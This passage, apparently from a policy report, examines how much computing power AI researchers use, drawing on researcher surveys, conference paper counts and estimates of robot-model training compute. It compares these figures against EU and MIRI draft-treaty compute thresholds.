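Three-quarters of respondents to CSET's survey had revised projects because they lacked compute, so the claim that this affects only a small minority is wrong if "affect" means changing someone's research. Gelles and colleagues seem to mean, more narrowly, that few researchers need the enormous amounts of compute used for large foundation models. The small number of respondents at the top of the GPU-hours scale supports that.

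The narrower point is relevant to compute thresholds and caps. The 76% figure has little bearing on them, but it is a reason for concern about chip controls, which can make shortages worse.

However, we can't work out from these results how many researchers depend on foundation models. Foundation models were not among the five main fields respondents could choose, and the paper has no count of people who train or adapt them. It mentions language modellers as a group with unusual needs, but says there were too few for strong conclusions. A vision researcher who fine-tuned a released model would have reported the GPU-hours for the fine-tuning but not the compute used to train the original model.

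When CSET invited comments on the proposed national research resource, some respondents brought up large pre-trained models themselves. The tools they mentioned included "open source and pre-trained GPT3 and DALL-E". These were then OpenAI's best-known language and image models, and OpenAI had not released the parameters of either. So by mid-2022 at least a few researchers wanted large models trained by others, and a cap on training compute could affect them indirectly.

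### The people who did not answer

Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's list responded. At CSET's May 2023 event on the survey, moderator Tim Hwang asked how anyone could trust the results with so few replies. Musser answered that many of the email addresses were probably dead, and that the number of responses matters much more than the response rate.

Some of the addresses may well have been dead, since some came from papers that were six years old and academics move often. A larger sample reduces random error, which for 410 people is about five percentage points either way, but it doesn't reduce bias if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Researchers who were frustrated about compute may have been keener to fill in a survey about it, or staff at secretive companies, who use the most compute, may have been less willing. These two biases would push the results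 in opposite directions.

CSET collected 47 more responses by passing the survey around its networks, and adding them did not change the core results. This is only mildly reassuring, because those 47 people made up just 8% of the enlarged sample and would have needed very unusual answers to change the results much.

Some conclusions can hold even when a sample is heavily biased. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of respondents were very heavy users, and that such people were half as likely as others to reply. Their true share would then be about 10%. If they were a fifth as likely to reply, it would be about 21%, which is still a minority, though not a small one. A gap as wide as the one between 90% and 52% would probably remain too, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

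The survey also closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many researchers have changed what they work on since then. CSET's data on fields and GPU-hours describe AI research before that release, partly as far back as 2017, because the questions about projects covered the previous five years.

### Choosing work that fits the chips

Gelles and Kinoshita were surprised that academics weren't more worried about compute. They told AIhub this was because academics without much compute had "already figured out how to work without it", by choosing subfields and projects that need less. One respondent reported doing this deliberately and happily, since "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

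At the 2023 event, Musser gave two possible reasons why some researchers use far more compute than others. One is access, where everybody would like to do compute-heavy work but only some people can get the chips. The other is self-selection, where people choose topics and methods that differ in how much they gain from extra compute. Musser thought the heaviest users' worries supported self-selection, because if access explained everything, one would expect the people with the fewest chips to complain most.

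Lack of access may have led people to choose low-compute work, which weakens that inference. Musser briefly acknowledged this possibility. A student in 2018 might have wanted to train language models, found that the department had two GPUs, and switched to studying how models handle grammar. In 2022, that person might not have rejected any project for lack of compute in the past two years or be worried about the next ten years. They would appear unconstrained in CSET's survey, because its questions don't distinguish people who never wanted more compute from those who gave up on it long ago.

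Researchers adapt to the compute they have, and many do work they value, which suggests that a cap on large training runs would leave most of the field's daily activity intact. But there were few very large projects in 2022 partly because few researchers could afford them. The 2022 count doesn't show how many would have chosen such projects if chips had been cheap, so it understates what people would give up under a permanent cap. Gelles and Kinoshita made a similar point when they told AIhub that more compute might still help the next set of researchers and make new problems solvable.

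Self-selection also affects who gains when governments provide chips. Musser argued that giving everyone compute could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because the heavy users are the ones ready to use it. CSET's report uses similar reasoning to say that restrictions may constrain some types of AI research more than others.

### Language researchers in 2021

A year before CSET's survey, a working group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main academic society for language processing, surveyed its own community. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports 312 responses from July 2021, none of them from Africa. This wasn't a random sample either, because the ACL emailed the survey to its members and people shared it on Twitter.

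Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Eight A100s running for a month at 40% utilisation do about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, a fortieth of the EU's lower figure. Fifteen people had more than 100 GPUs each and together held 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. The most anyone had was 3,000. If those were A100s and were all used to train one model, they would reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

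Lee and colleagues found more frustration than CSET's headline results suggest. In the previous year, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects. The two surveys are compatible, because CSET also found compute shortages to be common but asked people to rank them against other problems, while Lee and colleagues asked only whether a shortage had occurred. Language researchers may also have felt shortages more, since their field was already turning to large models.

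About a third of respondents thought that the community would often or always have valued their work more if they'd had more compute. A later study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the advantage is real but small. It drew on 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences. Among those from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough hardware detail, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher, after adjusting for factors such as topic and year. But the study included only published papers, so it missed any that were rejected for thin experiments.

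Lee and colleagues also asked about pretrained models, which makes their survey more informative than CSET's on indirect effects. Of their respondents, 76% said their work would benefit if developers released smaller versions of such models along with the large ones. Lee and colleagues point out that many researchers could only fine-tune models, and that fine-tuning requires someone to have made the trained parameters available. So in 2021 much of the natural language processing community already relied on what better-equipped groups chose to release. Few of these researchers could have trained a model large enough to approach a compute cap, but a cap would have affected many of them if it had stopped the releases.

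### Academics in 2024

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics in April 2024, after ChatGPT's release. They recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and received 50 responses from 35 institutions around the world. About 60% of the responses came from doctoral students. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but the questions were more concrete than CSET's, covering which GPUs people could use for an experiment and for how long.

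The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped academics could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Of all respondents, 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, so they depended on whatever their university owned. One respondent, at an American liberal arts college with no cluster, had only a desktop with four RTX 3090s. A Swiss respondent said that the country's universities would soon share a large stock of H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues checked this and put the number at 10,000.

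At 40% utilisation, four A100s perform about 2 × 10^20 FLOP in five days. Sixteen running for a week, or four for a month, perform about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. These totals are nearly 50,000 times and about 8,000 times below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and both are below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

In this small sample, between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for things like fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones. Only 17% (eight or nine people) pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

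Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's compute at three out of five or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues write that most of them wanted to run more expensive experiments and would do so if they had the hardware. This suggests that the CSET results don't show academics to be content with low-compute work. However, these respondents chose to answer a survey about scarce GPUs, so one would expect them to be dissatisfied.

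Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how much pretraining an academic group could manage. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs for three days. With standard settings, four A100s would have needed 41 days. With the best combination of known efficiency methods, they needed 18, without any change to the model or the way it learns. Even if the chips ran at top speed throughout, the 18-day run would use under 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the EU's lower figure. Academics with a few weeks and some engineering skill can therefore pretrain models while staying far below any threshold now in law.

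### What has changed since

The papers Chen and colleagues collected run to 2025 and give some idea of how equipment has changed. In 2020, the median paper with usable figures reported GPUs with a combined top speed of 9.1 × 10^13 FLOP per second. By 2025, the median had risen about 14-fold to 1.25 × 10^15, the combined top speed of four A100s. The increase came mostly from researchers moving to newer chips and using three to eight of them. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count reported using nine or more.

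These figures fit well with the typical four GPUs in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, though they cover only language research. About half of the 2025 papers left out the type of chip, the number of chips, or both. Chen and colleagues measured hardware but not how long it ran, so estimating FLOP from their figures requires another guess. If the median paper's GPUs had run for a whole month at 40% utilisation, they would have performed 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

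At the same rate of growth, the median paper's hardware would be able to do 10^22 FLOP in a month by about 2029, which might bring the typical language researcher within reach of the MIRI draft's approval requirement. The hardware would not be able to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month until the early 2040s, even if the EU never raised that threshold.

Researchers may be going further with some of the choices that Gelles and Kinoshita described. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4* (2025), an investor's count of the chips that research papers mention, suggests that expensive GPUs and better open models could be leading researchers to run existing models and fine-tune them lightly. It also notes that researchers who use shared clouds or a company's online model are less likely to name the chips involved. A researcher who switches from training models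 to using someone else's will then seem to need less compute, but will depend more on the few groups that still train large ones.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers both what they work on and how much compute they use. Allen and Taufer's discussion of GPU access in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relied on the 2024 finding of four GPUs and no cloud budget. They called for new surveys, interviews or workshops with researchers at different kinds of institution. Averages may now obscure larger differences between departments than they used to. Between the two most recent years of data, research spending at the best-funded tenth of US computing departments rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million, while the figures for the bottom quarter barely changed.

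Two narrower surveys fill part of the gap. *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a questionnaire by Technopolis and London Economics for a British government study of demand up to 2035, asks users about their current and expected GPU needs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) includes a survey, but only of researchers who had written papers on foundation models, so it can't show what share of AI researchers work on such models.

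## How much published research concerns foundation models

The surveys of AI researchers are small, and the broadest one closed before ChatGPT came out. Published papers are easier to count, and several groups have estimated how many concern foundation models. For leading AI conferences in 2025, the estimates range from about a fifth to two-fifths, depending on the method. Papers on pretraining, the stage that usually takes the most compute, are much rarer, probably around 5% or less.

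### Eight conferences, 2022 to 2024

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, by Yuexing Hao, Yue Huang and colleagues, has the most detailed count. It covers 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "foundation model", "language model" and "VLM" (a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text). They found 5,889 matching papers, about 17%. The share rose from 2.07% in 2022 to 10.29% in 2023 and 34.64% in 2024.

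That is nearly a seventeenfold rise in two years, but the 2022 figure is too low, so the real growth was smaller. Hao and colleagues record no foundation-model papers in 2022 at ICLR or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. But ICLR 2022 published the paper on LoRA, a widely used method for efficient fine-tuning, and its full title includes "Large Language Models". For NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, Hao and colleagues give 0.40% in 2022. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that about 3% of NeurIPS papers in 2021 studied or experimented on just one family of language models, Google's BERT and its close relatives.

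The 2024 figure depends heavily on the choice of conferences:

| Conference | Subject | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Machine learning | 2.4% | 13.0% |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 1.2% | 17.3% |
| EACL | Language | 8.1% | 32.1% |
| NAACL | Language | not held | 45.9% |
| COLM | Language | not held | 49.8% |
| EMNLP | Language | 29.4% | 56.2% |
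| ACL | Language | 12.7% | 59.5% |

Five of the eight conferences are about language. At the three general conferences, the share of papers concerning foundation models was between 13% and 17%, less than half the overall figure of 34.64%. For the overall figure to be that high, the language conferences must have supplied roughly half of that year's papers, though language research makes up far less than half of AI research.

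The sample has no vision or robotics conference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the two main robotics conferences (ICRA and IROS) drew a combined 15,000 or so people in 2025, compared with about 12,600 for ACL and EMNLP. If the sample had included robotics and vision in proportion to their size, the share could have been well below 34.64%, although vision researchers were also adopting foundation models quickly.

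The keyword search misses some foundation-model papers and wrongly counts others as foundation-model research. Only half of the papers at COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, matched. One likely reason is that the list of phrases doesn't include "LLM", so the search would miss an abstract that never spells out the abbreviation. It would also miss most work on image generators such as Stable Diffusion, because people usually call them diffusion models. A single mention is enough for a match, so the search would count a paper whose abstract says that a tiny classifier beats large language models at sorting emails.

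Counting only accepted papers may inflate the share too. ICLR makes its rejected and withdrawn submissions public, and in 2024, 11.9% of those matched the keywords, compared with 17.3% of accepted papers. Foundation-model papers were apparently more likely to be accepted, so they made up a smaller share of the research people were doing than of the papers ICLR published.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

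Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used a stricter method on 80,814 papers from ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and CVPR, the leading vision conference. Their software extracted a few key phrases for each paper, mostly from its title and author-supplied keywords, so a passing mention in the abstract would not normally count. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their key phrases until 2022. The count rose to 944 in 2023 (8% of that year's papers) and 3,720 in 2025 (19%).

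Estimates of how many papers concern foundation models depend heavily on the method. Khanbayov and Kurban gave the label "large language models" to 447 of ACL's 4,547 papers in 2025, or 10%, whereas the keyword search by Hao and colleagues matched 59.5% of ACL papers a year earlier. Researchers were still using language models in 2025, but the models were probably so common at ACL by then that authors no longer treated them as the topic.

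*Vision Language Models* (Lin, 2025) gives a generous estimate, based on checking the abstracts of 26,104 papers against word lists for 35 topics. The share with a vision-language or language-model label rose from 16% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, when it was 39.5% at CVPR and 40.7% at ICLR. The rise is less certain than the 2025 level because the two years cover different papers. The 2023 data include NeurIPS, but the 2025 data don't, because Lin published before that year's conference. Lin also has 4,372 papers for ICLR 2023, while Khanbayov and Kurban count only 1,573 accepted papers, so most of Lin's must have been rejected or withdrawn submissions.

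Word lists also produce false matches. Among the vision-language papers, Lin finds that the most mentioned model is ALIGN, a 2021 Google system, which appears in about 5% of abstracts. CLIP, a much more widely used model of the same kind, appears in 0.2%. Lin converted all the text to lower case first, so the software almost certainly counted the ordinary verb "align".

*What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), on the personal website PIRA Blog, found an "LLM or foundation-model signal" in 2,260 of 5,410 posters, or 41.8%. The poster total is close to the 5,355 papers that ICLR (2026) reports accepting, out of 19,525 submissions. That 41.8% is barely higher than Lin's ICLR figure for 2025. The share may be levelling off, but the two counts used different word lists, which could easily change the result by more than a point.

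| Source | Conferences | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Three machine-learning, five language | 2024 | 35% |
| Hao and colleagues | The three machine-learning ones only | 2024 | 13–17% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2025 | 19% |
| Lin | CVPR, ICLR | 2025 | 40% |
| PIRA Blog | ICLR | 2026 | 42% |

Foundation models appear to be the main subject of about a fifth of papers at the leading conferences and to play some part in about two-fifths. At the main language conferences, they already played a part in more than half of papers in 2024. Musser's remark that language modellers are a minority of AI researchers still looks right for the field as a whole, though that minority is now large.

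Part of the rise at general machine-learning conferences such as ICLR comes from language researchers sending papers there instead of to language conferences, without changing their topic. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed active language researchers and found that about 80% of their papers went to the ACL family of conferences until 2020. By 2025 this had fallen to 63%, while the share going to general machine-learning conferences had risen from about 4% to 31%.

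These counts cover a small, prestigious part of the literature. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study published 14,399 papers that year, less than 6% of the total. About 124,000 of the 258,000 appeared in journals, which none of these counts include. The counts also don't cover all of arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers first. This is a guess, but fashionable topics probably take up a larger share of the top conferences than of other publications. If so, foundation models' share of all AI research is lower than in these counts.

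### Papers and people

Limits on compute affect researchers and their projects, and the share of papers about foundation models can be a poor measure of how many of either are affected. Suppose one group of ten researchers writes 12 papers a year on language models, while another ten build robots and write three. Foundation models would account for 80% of the papers but half of the researchers.

Foundation-model research may well produce papers faster than average. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 foundation-model papers, and the median project took 123 days. Research that involves building hardware or enrolling patients can't move that fast.

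Paper counts also leave out people who don't publish, including much of the staff of the companies that train the largest models. And many researchers would count as working both on foundation models and on other subjects, because they might publish a paper on language models and one on medical images in the same year.

From 2026 on, the number of papers is an even weaker guide to the number of people working on a subject, because AI systems can now do much of the writing. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, more than in any earlier month. In October it began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, citing a rise in thin and machine-written work. It seems plausible that such papers are disproportionately about language models, since the experiments need only a computer. If so, paper counts will overstate how many people have moved into the subject.

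### Studying a model and training one

Most papers on foundation models don't train one from scratch. Hao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, assign each paper to a stage of the model lifecycle. It classified 48.7% as inference, meaning work on how a finished model behaves or how to run it efficiently and safely. Another 36.1% concerned post-training, such as fine-tuning a model for medical questions. Only 13.3% were about pretraining.

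In 2024, 34.64% of papers at the eight conferences concerned foundation models. If 13.3% of those were about pretraining, then roughly 4.6% of all papers were. The same calculation gives roughly 2% for ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, where about 15% of papers matched, and a little over 5% for 2025, using Lin's figure of 40%.

These products apply the same split between stages to every year, although the 13.3% is an average over 2022 to 2024. Hao and colleagues found that papers on inference grew fastest, so the pretraining share was probably below 13.3% by 2024. Lin sees a similar shift in vision, where self-supervised pretraining (learning from unlabelled data) peaked as a topic around 2023 and then declined. Researchers were increasingly adapting strong existing models.

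The sorting may also overstate how many papers concern pretraining. GPT-4o mini had to choose whichever of three labels, "pre-trained", "post-trained" or "inference", best fitted the experiments. A paper that tests somebody else's pre-trained model belongs under "inference", but a small language model might label it "pre-trained". The final label was the majority vote of five runs, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

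Much published research concerns foundation models, but little of it involves pretraining one. Many of the papers that do involve pretraining test an idea on a model with a few hundred million parameters, far below any legal threshold. Most of the other foundation-model papers start from an existing model, so limits on training compute could affect them only indirectly.

### How much compute a typical project could use

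The papers and the survey together allow an upper estimate for an ordinary foundation-model project. Among accepted papers that gave a number, the median was four GPUs, and the A100 was the most common type. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days, or about 10.6 million seconds. Suppose the four chips ran day and night for the whole project at 40% utilisation:

4 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 10.6 million ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP

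That is about half the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty would require approval. It is a nineteenth of the EU's lower figure of 10^23 FLOP and nearly 1,900 times less than the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

A real project would use much less computation on any one model. Researchers spend weeks reading, fixing code and writing up while the GPUs sit idle or run other people's jobs, and the project's own computation is spread over many runs. If the project used the GPUs a quarter of the time and its largest run took a tenth of that computation, that run would use about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

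Larger projects scale in proportion. At the same utilisation for the same 123 days, these are the numbers of A100s needed to reach each limit:

| Limit | A100s running for 123 days |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI draft, approval) | 8 |
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, lower figure) | 75 |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft, cap) | 750 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 7,500 |

Ordinary academic groups could cross the threshold in the first row. Most projects in the study used between one and eight GPUs, and a group with eight could in principle cross 10^22 FLOP by spending four months on a single run. Four H100s, which are about three times as fast, could also cross it. Nearly everyone who publishes at these conferences lacks the compute to cross the thresholds in the other rows.

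Published GPU counts can be too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the published count with the first author's own account for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% fewer. Some authors explained that they had run experiments not included in the paper. Doubling the median to eight GPUs would raise the upper estimate to about 10^22 FLOP, which matters for the MIRI draft but not for current law.

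The sample of authors isn't ideal either. Hao and colleagues recruited them through university email lists and social media and gave each a $20 gift card. Only 36 of the papers had a first author from industry, and 267 had one from a university. Company projects may be longer or shorter than 123 days, and they probably have more chips.

### Missing numbers and very large ones

The median of four GPUs comes from a minority of papers. GPT-4o mini found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of the papers and the type in 24%, partly because it missed some that were reported. When two researchers read the 312 surveyed papers, they found a GPU count in 172 of them, while GPT-4o mini found one in 116. If it missed a third of the counts in all the other papers too, the true reporting rate would still be only about a quarter.

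Reporting of GPU details has improved, at least in language research. At the conferences Chen and colleagues studied, about 15% of papers gave full details in 2020, compared with about half in 2025.

Some of the papers that did not report GPU counts would have had little to report. A study that queries a company's chatbot over the internet uses no GPUs of its own, and nearly half of the foundation-model papers concern inference. Including those studies would lower the median. Papers from companies that keep their hardware secret would raise it, but there are fewer of them. Pretraining papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest, so the median of four GPUs is too low for the group that matters most for thresholds.

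The mean number of GPUs was 46, more than ten times the median. This gap may come from one or two wrong entries rather than from a few enormous projects, the usual cause. Hao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 933 GPUs, which is possible with a mean of 46 only if at least one paper has a count of about 18,800 or more. (The largest of a set of positive numbers is at least the average of their squares divided by their average.) Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model, one of the largest openly released models of its time, on about 16,000 GPUs. It is possible that an academic conference paper used more, but GPT-4o mini may have mistaken GPU-hours for GPUs.

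The inequality is still real, because Chen and colleagues found it with different data. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of language papers by hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported GPU capability. Papers on language modelling, code models and AI agents had the most, and papers on syntax or sentiment analysis generally had less. A project using 46 A100s for 123 days would reach about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is six times the approval level in the MIRI draft but below both EU figures.

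### The models above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 models released by mid-2025 that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve companies developed them, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19. Three are video generators, and the rest are language models or general-purpose models built around language. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models of this size and found none, so it knew of no models in those fields that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have covered by then.

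The two models on the list that exceed 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Companies rarely disclose training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI cannot tell whether another 22 models passed 10^25 FLOP.

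The list is now well over a year old, and the numbers have grown. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote that tens more models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Kumar and Manning project 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

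A lower threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, would cover many more models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that level in May 2025, and fewer than half of them were prominent enough for its main database. Even so, 324 models over several years is far fewer than the 5,889 foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues found at eight conferences in three years.

The contrast is sharper in FLOP. If each of those 5,889 papers had used the upper estimate of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, their total would be about 3 × 10^25, less than the estimated 3.8 × 10^25 used to train Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. A few very large projects would raise the papers' real total, and idle GPUs would lower it. Kumar and Manning calculated that about 90% of the 2023 training compute for notable models in Epoch AI's database went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one, while models between 5 × 10^20 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP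 got roughly 0.1%. The database leaves out most small models, but adding them wouldn't change these shares much.

This is why a regulator could cover most of the compute that goes into training while leaving most papers alone.

### Academia's shrinking part in large models

Universities used to train many of the most compute-intensive models. From about 650 notable models, Besiroglu and colleagues selected those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories made around 65% of these in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams made 81%.

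A database of "notable" models could exaggerate this decline, since companies find it easier to make a product famous. To avoid this, Besiroglu and colleagues dropped models that qualified only because many people used them. The remaining models were highly cited, historically important or the best at some task when they came out. The decline is also too large to blame on selection alone.

The decline in academic-only research was steepest for foundation models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that Besiroglu and colleagues counted for 2022, industry laboratories alone made 16 and a university alone made one. The largest self-supervised model by a team under academic leadership was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences using a US government supercomputer. Its training used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

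Besiroglu and colleagues point to engineering as well as money, because keeping hundreds of chips working together takes specialist staff that few university groups employ. They add that academics have more varied interests and may see little scientific value in pushing a well-explored method further, which fits Musser's point about self-selection.

The gap has widened since. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025. Industry made 87 of them, industry and academia together made five, and academia alone made one. But among AI publications from 2024 whose authors' employers are known, 68% came from academia and 11% from industry.

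About three-quarters of the published research on foundation models comes from universities, which train almost none of the large models. Hao and colleagues classified some 6,500 foundation-model papers, including a few hundred that ICLR had rejected, by the senior author's employer. They attributed 4,851 to universities and 1,425 to companies.

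## Robotics

None of the paper counts includes a robotics conference, and only 72 respondents to CSET's survey worked in robotics. The best evidence on how much compute the field needs comes from estimates for individual robot models. In mid-2025, the largest of these used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models, and most of that compute went into language and image models trained before any robot training began. Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have become some of the best robot controllers, which ties robotics more closely to the models that compute limits target.

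### How a robot model works

For decades engineers have programmed factory robots by writing out every movement, whereas a robot model learns its movements from recorded examples. Many current robot models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into a sequence of arm positions.

VLA developers usually start from a small vision-language model that someone else has trained on pictures and text from the internet. This model can already recognise a cup and interpret the instruction. Michael notes in an August 2026 essay on the Substack ameliakmichael that the company Physical Intelligence built its π0 model on an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and that its competitor Figure used one with 7 billion for Helix, which controls a humanoid. Physical Intelligence then attached a second network, the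 action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short stretch of movement.

To collect training data, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. People may do this hundreds of times for one task, according to a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The developer then trains a model to reproduce the recorded movements when it receives similar images and instructions.

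The robot also needs fast control software. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) describes a planning layer that updates a few times a second and an action layer that sends motor commands hundreds of times a second. A humanoid that waited for the next plan before correcting its balance would fall over. The action layer is small, so most of the training compute goes into the vision-language model and the robot training.

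### Epoch AI's 26 models

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the training compute of models for manipulation, meaning tasks where a robot handles objects. It gathered candidates from two public lists of robotics papers, two experts and its own database, and added a few notable models that these sources had missed. It kept only models tested on a real robot, and dropped many because it couldn't estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. That left 26 models, released between 2018 and June 2025.

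To compare robot models with frontier models, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the 14 robot models that had ranked among the five largest when they came out, and did the same for AI models in general. In August 2025 the general line was about 100 times higher, which is where the 1% comes from. That figure is rough, and based on the 90% range around the robot line alone, it could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 5%. Many robot models were much further behind. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, used 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from that July.

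These totals include upstream compute. If a model's parameters affect what the robot does, Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train them. The total for Google's RT-2, for example, includes the compute used to train the vision-language model it started from, as well as the image and language models used to build that vision-language model.

Counted this way, the 26 models compare with the limits as follows:

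| Limit (FLOP) | Robot models above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 (MIRI draft, approval) | 15 |
| 10^23 (EU, lower figure) | 9 |
| 10^24 (MIRI draft, cap) | 3 |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 0 |
| 10^26 (US states) | 0 |

Two of the three models above 10^24 FLOP, PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, date from 2022. In both, Google used its large language model PaLM to choose the robot's next step. Training PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists exactly that figure for both robot systems. The third is an Nvidia Cosmos video model that researchers at Meta fine-tuned on robot recordings. No developer in the dataset used anything close to 10^24 FLOP to teach a robot.

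The record dates from 2022, so the highest totals did not grow over the next three years. Epoch AI's trend line rises more than fourfold a year and would have reached 10^25 FLOP around August 2026, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because the two largest points are that old.

The zero in the table may be an undercount, because Epoch AI had to leave out some models. One was Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, which is built on the general-purpose Gemini 2.0. Google hasn't published the training compute for Gemini 2.0, but Epoch AI estimates that the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so Gemini Robotics could well have passed 10^25 if upstream compute is included. Epoch AI did search papers and industry news in July 2025 for larger robot training runs, but found no convincing evidence of any.

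### What a rule would have to count

Most of the compute used to train OpenVLA, an open robot model from Stanford and several partners, went into pretraining the language model it was built on. That model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The robotics group's own training ran for 14 days on 64 A100s, which comes to about 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI puts the total at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the EU's lower figure of 10^23. The group's own training was about a tenth of both the total and the EU figure.

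Epoch AI separated out robot-training compute for only 10 of the 26 models it examined. Among those 10, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, a model for humanoid robots, used the most, at about 10^23 FLOP.

None of the existing laws would have burdened these projects much, whichever way one counts their compute. In the EU, a model that produces only arm movements would probably be out of scope, like the chess and weather models the Commission gives as examples. A few of the nine can generate text or video and might be in scope. Robot training also stayed below the EU's fine-tuning threshold of one-third of the original model's compute, using about an eighth for OpenVLA and a fifth for GR00T-N1.5.

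The MIRI draft comes closer to limiting robotics. It caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, and training an existing model to control robots is a kind of post-training, so GR00T-N1.5 was already at about the limit. To train a bigger successor the same way, Nvidia would have needed one of the draft's exceptions for specific applications.

Generated data could change the answer more than anything else. Nvidia produced some of the training data for GR00T-N1, the previous version, with its Cosmos models, which generate video of what might happen next in a scene. Epoch AI left this compute out, as it does for frontier models. It estimates that the largest Cosmos model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a regulator added that to the total for GR00T-N1, the result would be more than 20 times larger:

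| What the rule counts | Model | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Robot training only | GR00T-N1.5 | about 10^23 |
| Robot training and upstream compute | GR00T-N1.5 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus training the largest Cosmos model | GR00T-N1 | about 3.1 × 10^24 |

On a natural reading, the Commission's method is narrower than the last row because it counts the compute used to generate data with the video model but not the compute used to train that model. A rule for "training compute" would also have to specify whether to count the ordinary physics calculations that make up some of a physics simulator's work. For example, OpenAI's 2019 robot hand learned to handle a Rubik's cube in simulation, and Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP leaves out the simulator.

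### Why robot developers have used so little

Epoch AI thinks that data is the main constraint. It points out that many of the best manipulation systems come from companies that also train frontier models, so a lack of chips can't be the reason. For example, Google DeepMind's robot model ALOHA Unleashed, from September 2024, used about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the company released earlier that year.

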